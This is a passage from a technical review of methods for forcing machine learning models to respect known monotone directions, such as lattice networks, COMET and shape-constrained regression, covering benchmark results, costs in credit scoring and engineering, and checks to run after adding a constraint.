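The prediction at the centre is the average, 18.75. The function rises with both inputs because every value in the table is at least as high as its neighbours above and to the left. Training only has to preserve those inequalities. But the table doubles in size with each added input, from 16 corners for four inputs to about a million for 20. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices with adjustable curves for single inputs.

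Sartor and colleagues keep ReLU but alternate it with its mirror image, $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which returns negative inputs unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. One bends upwards and the other downwards, and together they can form a step:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(0.5 - \alpha x)\big)$$

This is 0 when $\alpha x$ is below −0.5, is 1 when it is above 0.5, and rises steadily in between. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers of this kind, with non-negative weights, can match any increasing function at any finite set of points.

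They then remove the restriction on the weights. In their layer, a connection with a positive weight $w$ contributes $w\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, and one with a negative weight contributes $w\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Neither contribution decreases as $x$ increases, so ordinary training can't produce a reversal. The sign of the weight only determines whether the contribution is convex or concave in $x$.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) constrains a type of network that learns a separate curve for every connection. Each curve is increasing if its coefficients are in increasing order. The first coefficient can take any value, and each later one adds $e^{\omega}$ to the one before it, where $\omega$ is the trained number. Since $e^{\omega}$ is always positive, training cannot put the coefficients out of order. An engineer can plot every curve, as in an additive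 model, but in a network with several layers no single curve shows an input's whole effect.

### Results on standard tests

Researchers usually compare these designs on five public data sets. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first three data sets and error for the last two. Its first three rows come from Sartor and colleagues' comparison. The smooth min-max figures come from Krasnov and colleagues' comparison and show the best variant for each data set.

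| Network | Reoffending | Loan default | Heart disease | Blog comments | Car fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Original min-max | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 0.154 | 7.51 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 0.149 | 7.34 |
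| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6 | 65.5 | 89.6 | 0.154 | 6.7 |

The newer designs clearly beat the older ones at predicting car fuel economy, the test closest to engineering, where greater weight and horsepower should lower the mileage. The differences among the newer designs are too small to show which is best. Krasnov and colleagues report an error of 6.7 with an uncertainty of 4.2, while an earlier network with constrained curves had an error of 6.2. Krasnov and colleagues do not include Sartor and colleagues' network in their tables.

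Rankings of the older designs also vary between studies. In *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025), simple positive-weight networks did poorly on most of six public data sets and the original min-max network did well. This is roughly the opposite of the ranking in the table, so tuning probably matters as much as the design.

Krasnov and colleagues also tested their network on random polynomials that rise with every input. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for the constrained network, 0.02 for the smooth min-max network and 16,063 for the same kind of network without constraints. The constraint prevented severe overfitting, although such a function is the most favourable test for it. Krasnov and colleagues leave partial monotonicity, in which only some inputs have a direction, to future work.

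### Training on counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* presents COMET, a 2020 method that leaves the design of a ReLU network alone. It alternates between training and searching for reversals:

1. Train the network on the data.
2. For each training case, use a solver to find the worst counterexamples: the setting of the constrained inputs at or below the case's own with the highest prediction, and the one at or above with the lowest.
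3. Add these to the training data. For a numerical output, label the case and its counterexamples with the average of their predictions.
4. Train again, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Ben Braiek and colleagues later used a similar cycle to repair their aircraft networks. The cycle used in the COMET experiments removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples on test data, so it does not by itself guarantee that a network respects the direction.

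COMET guarantees the direction by correcting the network's output at prediction time. If the output should rise with the constrained inputs, COMET replaces each prediction with the network's highest prediction at the same or lower values of those inputs. This turns the earlier example of 3, 6, 4 and 2 into 3, 6, 6 and 6. A second version uses the lowest prediction at the same or higher values, which gives 2, 2, 2 and 2, and COMET keeps whichever version fits the training data better. With several constrained inputs, the solver must search over all of them together, because correcting them one at a time can leave reversals.

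When predicting car fuel economy with three constrained inputs, the ordinary network had a squared error of 9.33. Retraining reduced it to 8.63, and the full method, with the guarantee, had an error of 8.81. The correction takes up to a few seconds per prediction, compared with 48 minutes to find the worst reversal anywhere in the network. That is acceptable for checking one design, but an optimiser that tries a million designs would need more than 11 days at one second each.

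### Gaussian processes with slope information

Gaussian process regression starts from a probability distribution over smooth functions and narrows it to those that pass close to the data. It suits small data sets and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so an engineer can add the information that the slope is not negative at chosen points, much like extra measurements.

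How far such a statement reaches depends on the length scale $\ell$, which sets how quickly the function can vary. For the most common type of Gaussian process, the correlation between the slopes at two points a distance $d$ apart, before any data, is

$$\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{\ell^2}\right) e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}.$$

In a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between the slopes at two points along an input is 0.66 when the points are half a length scale apart and zero when they are a full length scale apart. The points where the slope's sign is imposed therefore have to be closer together than the length scale, so a model with several inputs needs many of them. Even then, the direction is not guaranteed between the points. von Kurnatowski, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge*, consider it a drawback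 that the engineer has to choose the points in advance.

### Shape-constrained regression

Their own method lets an algorithm choose the points. The model is a polynomial, and the task is to minimise its squared error subject to

$$s_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every constrained input } j \text{ and every } \mathbf{x} \text{ in the range},$$

where $s_j$ is the expected sign. A range contains infinitely many points, so no computer can list all the constraints. The algorithm starts with a few and adds more where it needs them:

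1. Impose the constraints on a coarse grid and fit the polynomial.
2. For each constrained input, search the whole range for the point with the worst wrong slope.
3. If that slope exceeds a tolerance, add the point to the grid and fit again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, check a fine grid with 20 values per input. If any slope there exceeds the tolerance, add the worst points and fit again.

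Each fit is a convex quadratic program because a polynomial's slope depends linearly on its coefficients. Standard solvers can handle hundreds of coefficients and thousands of constraints in a few seconds. The tolerance limits the output's total change in the wrong direction, across an input's range, to 1% of the output's range.

von Kurnatowski and colleagues applied this to two processes with little data. In the first, a furnace and a laser heat a sheet of glass until it bends under its own weight. Experts expected the angle to increase with the furnace temperature and the number of laser passes. With five simulated points at a fixed number of passes, an ordinary polynomial and a Gaussian process both predicted a falling angle at high temperatures. The algorithm began with five constraint points and added four, all in that region.

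The second process was press hardening, with 60 measured points, four inputs and three known directions. The algorithm needed 246 rounds and 1,372 constraints, while imposing all three directions on the fine grid would require 480,000 constraints. The table compares the errors with those of projection, which fits an unconstrained model first and then finds the closest function with the right directions.

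| Data | Points | Coefficients | Error, adaptive method | Error, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bending | 25 | 36 | 0.66° | 1.25° |
| Press hardening | 60 | 210 | 10.1 HV | 28.8 HV |

HV is the Vickers hardness unit. These are errors on the training data, and both polynomials have more coefficients than there are data points. For press hardening, the adaptive method used a polynomial of degree 6, while projection started from one of degree 3. The results therefore show that a flexible model can fit the data and still respect the directions, but not that it predicts new cases better.

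Poursanidis and colleagues ran the missing test on the same press-hardening data. They held out a tenth of the points at a time and compared the adaptive method with a newer solver whose solutions must satisfy every constraint exactly. They also built an artificial problem with 30 noisy points from a known function that satisfies ten shape rules, and measured the error at 5,000 new points.

| Model | Press hardening, held-out error | Directions violated | Artificial problem, error at new points |
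|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 17.9 HV | 1 of 3 | 0.034 |
| Newer solver | 17.9 HV | 0 of 3 | 0.032 |
| Automated model search, smooth models only | 15.7 HV | 3 of 3 | 0.047 |
| Polynomial without constraints | not tested | not tested | 0.065 |

On the artificial problem, the constraints halved the polynomial's error, so correct knowledge of a function's shape can make up for scarce data. On the real data, the unconstrained search had a slightly lower error, but by much less than the variation between held-out groups. The adaptive method's violations may be small, since it allows slightly wrong slopes by design.

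Constraining the direction of an effect may not be enough, because the curve can still have the wrong shape. In one part of the range, the press-hardening polynomial predicted that hardness would rise faster and faster with cooling time, but the experts expected it to level off. The same algorithm can also limit curvature.

### Comparing the methods

Every method in the table needs the direction of each constrained input. The third column lists what else the engineer has to know or choose.

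| Method | Guarantee | Also needed | Models | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | No | Penalty weight, points to check | Networks with usable slopes | Extra slope calculations at each training step |
| Trend-line penalty (DIM) | No | Penalty weight | Networks trained in batches | Small |
| Sign-constrained or mixed-activation network | Yes, everywhere | Suitable activations | Networks built from these layers | About the same as an ordinary network |
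| Min-max network | Yes, everywhere | Number of groups and lines | Its own design | Low, but the original version is hard to train |
| Lattice network | Yes, within the grid | Input ranges, grid size | Its own design | Doubles with each input added to a lattice |
| COMET, retraining only | No | Input ranges | ReLU networks | Solver searches for every training case in each round |
| COMET with correction | Yes, within the range | Input ranges | ReLU networks | Up to a few seconds per prediction |
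| Gaussian process with slope points | No | Where to put the points | Gaussian processes | Grows quickly with the number of points |
| Adaptive shape-constrained regression | Only approximate | Input ranges, tolerance | Mainly polynomials | From 2 seconds to 44 minutes for 60 to 125 cases |
| The same with the newer solver | Yes, within the range | Input ranges | Models linear in their coefficients | From 6 seconds to 71 minutes for the same cases |

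## What do monotone constraints cost, and what do they fail to fix?

In the bladder cancer study, seven constraints did not reduce accuracy, while in Christchurch three constraints reduced it by 13 percentage points. The broadest measurement of this loss comes from credit scoring rather than engineering.

### The credit-risk benchmark

Koklev trained models to predict which borrowers or companies would default, using five public data sets and three boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). In each of the 15 comparisons, the constrained and unconstrained models had the same training cases, test cases, inputs and menu of settings. Koklev defined the price of monotonicity as the share of the score that the constraints take away:

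$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%$$

The third column below gives the range across the three libraries, and a negative loss is a gain. The last column is from another test, in which Koklev forced XGBoost to follow the opposite of every expected direction.

| Data set | Training cases | AUC lost | Constrained inputs | AUC lost with wrong signs |
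|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | −0.5 to 1.1% | 4 of 20 | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 41 of 64 | about 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 9 of 23 | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 6 of 10 | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 0.0 to 0.1% | 3 of 8 | 9.7% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest data sets. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest data set showed no detectable drop either, although with only 300 test cases a drop of 1% could easily have gone undetected. Koklev suggests that the drop depends on the number of constrained inputs relative to the amount of data, but five data sets are too few to confirm this. The Polish data set also differs from the others in that its inputs are accounting ratios. Many such ratios are calculated from the same accounting entries,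 so one ratio rarely changes alone.

AUC makes the loss on the Polish data look small. The fall from 0.90 to 0.88 is 2.2% of the score but 5% of the margin over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, got about 13% worse. A lender who sets interest rates from these probabilities would notice their larger error more than the change in ranking.

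Constraining XGBoost with the wrong signs raised its average AUC loss from 0.9% to 8.6%. On the Polish data, however, the loss was only 1.6 times as large as with the right signs, so those data barely favour the expected directions over their opposites. An engineer can run the same check by training one more model with the signs reversed. This tests whether the data fit the expected directions, but not whether those directions are true. On the bladder cancer data, forcing risk to fall with tumour stage would probably not hurt performance, because the recorded risk already falls with stage, which is the wrong direction.

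The way Koklev chose constraints also kept the performance loss small. Koklev added a constraint only when economic reasoning and the training data both supported it. An engineer who adds a constraint because the data contradict the physics should expect a larger loss.

### How the test data change the answer

Pannell, Rigby and Panoutsos (2022), in *Physics-informed regularisation procedure in neural networks*, measured the effect of a soft penalty under seven ways of withholding data. Their networks predict the impulse (momentum per unit area) that a nearby explosion delivers to a flat target. Impulse falls with distance, scaled for the size of the charge, and with the angle between the blast's path and a line perpendicular to the target. The data were 2,700 values from 18 simulations. Each test withheld a quarter of them:

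| Data withheld | Error, ordinary network | Error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Middle distances | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Middle angles | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Largest distances | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Smallest distances | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Largest angles | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Smallest angles | 4.08 | 3.23 |

Only the differences for random cases, middle angles and largest angles were statistically significant, at a lenient 10% level. An engineer who used the usual random split would have concluded that the penalty raised the error by half, even though it cut the error by a fifth at large angles.

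The random result is odd, because enforcing a correct direction shouldn't hurt predictions of data that follow it. The likely cause is that Pannell and colleagues gave the penalties a weight of 10,000 and stopped training after at most 100 passes through the data, so the networks may not have had time to fit both the values and the directions. Even with the penalty, at least one prediction still moved the wrong way in 19% to 59% of training passes, compared with 30% to 69% for the ordinary network.

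Newer engineering studies also find that direction constraints help most where data are scarce or missing. *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete* (2026) describes a model of how concrete deforms under pressure, trained on four sets of experiments. Under many conditions, the model with direction constraints was about as accurate as an unconstrained model trained on twice as much data.

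*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) penalises a network when its partial dependence curve departs from a known formula. In one simulated problem, the training data had no cases from the top quarter of one input's range. The penalty reduced the resulting damage in that quarter, and it worked much better when applied at evenly spaced points over the whole range than when applied only at the training cases. A formula contains far more information than a direction, so a direction constraint would probably help less. The input's effect can also still be reversed in individual cases, because the penalty applies only to the average.

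Physics doesn't always supply a direction. In *Constrained neural softening functions for the Mullins effect in parameter-dependent materials*, Klein, Fey and colleagues (2026) model how rubber softens after its first stretch. No physical law fixes how the softening depends on the rubber's composition, so they compare an unrestricted network with one constrained to increase and one constrained to decrease. They conclude that suitable constraints can improve accuracy. Choosing a direction this way requires separate data to check the choice.

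### Why the cost ranges from nothing to 13 points

A constraint can only improve the fit if the true relationship obeys it and the apparent reversals are noise. For isotonic regression, this is a theorem. Let $m_i$ be the true averages, in the right order, $y_i$ the noisy measured ones and $g_i$ the corrected ones. Then, whatever the noise,

$$\sum_i w_i (g_i - m_i)^2 \le \sum_i w_i (y_i - m_i)^2.$$

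Suppose the true averages are 30, 33 and 36 and noise swaps the last two, giving 30, 36 and 33. Isotonic regression replaces these with 30, 34.5 and 34.5, and the total squared error falls from 18 to 4.5.

This benefit shrinks as the data grow. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) predicted ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, using nine directions drawn from a survey of clinicians. It trained XGBoost with and without these directions as constraints, on 300 samples at each size from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained models ranked patients better when trained on 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds ranked them equally well from 300 upwards. With 68,345 training patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77, but the unconstrained model's average curves still moved the wrong way in places.

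The cost is different when the reversed association is real in the records. In the pipe records, life rises by 1 year per unit of pressure because of the thicker walls, although the true effect is a fall of 2 years. If thickness is missing from the data, the best model that obeys "life never rises with pressure" is flat. The table compares three models on new pipes from the same stock and on pipes that all have the same average wall thickness, with the same spread of pressures:

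| Model's slope for pressure | R², same stock | R², uniform walls |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (unconstrained) | 0.64 | −1.25 |
| 0 (constrained) | 0 | 0 |
| −2 (true effect) | −5.1 | 1 |

On the same stock, the model loses its entire score under the constraint, and more data would not recover it. On the uniform pipes, the constrained model is the better of the two that an engineer could have trained, but it is still useless for predicting pipe life because the constraint removed the wrong effect without adding the right one.

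The loss in Christchurch could be of this kind. Kumar found an even larger gap with cross-validation, in which each tenth of the sites takes a turn as test data: 83.2% without the constraints against 67.4% with them. But this doesn't rule out the possibility, because all the sites come from the same earthquake and the same city. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that unrecorded soil conditions explain some of the reversed patterns. If so, the unconstrained model may be using the level of shaking as a marker for parts of the city with particular soils, which would raise its score in Christchurch but lower it elsewhere. Only a test on sites from another earthquake could show how much of the 13-point loss is of this kind.

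The engineer therefore needs to test both models on data from another site, period or range in which the suspected cause of the reversal is absent or different. If the constrained model predicts better there, the association that the constraint removed was misleading. If the unconstrained model still predicts better, the association holds more widely, and the engineer should re-examine the prior and what the data leave out.

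A constrained model won't necessarily outperform an unconstrained one at a new location. Abbas and colleagues also tested their bladder cancer models on hospitals left out of training, and both versions had an AUC of 0.721. All the hospitals belonged to one British trial and may well have treated advanced tumours in similar ways, so the same reversed pattern could have appeared in each.

### Limits and magnitudes

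Direction constraints don't enforce limits on the output, as Kumar's proofs showed. Kumar mentions capping the output as a possible remedy. For the rule against predicting spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the capped log-odds would be

$$f_{\text{capped}} = \begin{cases} \min(f, 0) & \text{if groundwater is deeper than 5 m} \\ f & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cap keeps the directions intact because it only lowers predictions, and only where groundwater is deepest and risk should be lowest. A cap for distant sites with weak shaking is safe for the same reason. A cap in the middle of an input's range could reverse an effect, because the prediction could drop where the cap begins and rise again where it ends.

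A constraint doesn't correct the size of an effect either. Suppose an engineer needs 41 MPa concrete and currently uses a water-to-cement ratio of 0.50, which gives 33.7 MPa by Abrams's formula. A model that doubles the true effect predicts 41.2 MPa at a ratio of 0.45. The formula gives 37.5 MPa at that ratio, so the mix would be 3.5 MPa below the required strength, even though the model passes every direction test.

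Constraints are more likely to cause underestimates, because a constraint that conflicts with the data usually flattens the estimated effect, as it did for tumour stage. When the response is flat, an optimiser in a design search can change that input without penalty.

### Reversals carried by another input

As InterpretML's developers warned, training can also get around a constraint by using a correlated input. Let $x$ be an input that should never lower the output, and let $p$ be an unconstrained input that rises with it. Suppose training produces the model

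$$f = -2p.$$

Raising $x$ with $p$ fixed changes nothing, so the model passes every direction test on $x$. But if $p$ rises by one unit whenever $x$ does, the prediction falls by 2 for each unit of $x$. For a linear model with slopes $\beta_x$ and $\beta_p$, the change per unit of $x$ is

$$\beta_x + \delta\beta_p,$$

where $\delta$ is the rise in $p$ that accompanies one unit of $x$. The constraint guarantees only that $\beta_x$ isn't negative.

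The test score may barely change when a constrained model switches from $x$ to a proxy $p$. Suppose the output in the records falls with $x$, and $p$ is a copy of $x$ with added noise unrelated to the output. If $r$ is the correlation between $x$ and $p$, a linear model that uses only $p$ has an R² equal to $r^2$ times the R² it would get from $x$. With a correlation of 0.95, that is about 90% of the original R². A small drop in test score may therefore mean that the data agreed with the prior all along, or that the reversal has moved to another column.

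Abbas and colleagues anticipated this and left out composite scores that encode tumour stage or carcinoma in situ. They say that the constrained model regained its accuracy by using the eleven unconstrained inputs. But four of its five most important inputs, such as the rate of earlier recurrences, were constrained in directions that conflicted less with the data. So it is unclear how much of the reversed signal the model recovered from other columns and how much was unnecessary for its accuracy.

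Whether the fall of 2 is an error depends on what $p$ is. If $x$ and $p$ are the radius and perimeter of the same object, neither can change alone, so the prior applies to the joint change and the model gets the direction of the effect wrong. But if $x$ is the severity of a disease and $p$ is a treatment that sicker patients receive, a lower predicted risk may be correct.

When the joint change is a real reversal, the engineer can also constrain $p$ if its direction is known, or combine the two columns into one. Deleting $p$ also works if no other column can take its place. Any of these changes may lower the test score, because the model can no longer fit the association through $p$.

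### What to test after adding a constraint

A constrained model's zero violation rate shows that the software enforced the constraint. It isn't evidence that the model learned the physics. Koklev's wrong-sign models would also pass every test of the directions they were given, including the one that lost 21% of its AUC. Repeating the constrained test is still worthwhile as a check for software faults and miscoded columns, but the more informative tests cover things that the constraint doesn't guarantee:

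1. Train an unconstrained copy on the same data and run the direction tests on that. Its violations show where the constraint is overriding the data.
2. Move each constrained input together with the inputs that would change alongside it in practice.
3. Compare the size of the response with a formula, a simulation or an experiment at a few points, and look for constrained inputs that no longer have any effect.
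4. Check thresholds and joint conditions separately, with a solver if the model allows it.
5. Score both versions on data in which the suspected confounding is absent or different.
6. Leave one well-established direction out of the constraints and test whether the model follows it anyway. Passing that test says something about what the model learned, because nothing in its construction forced the answer.
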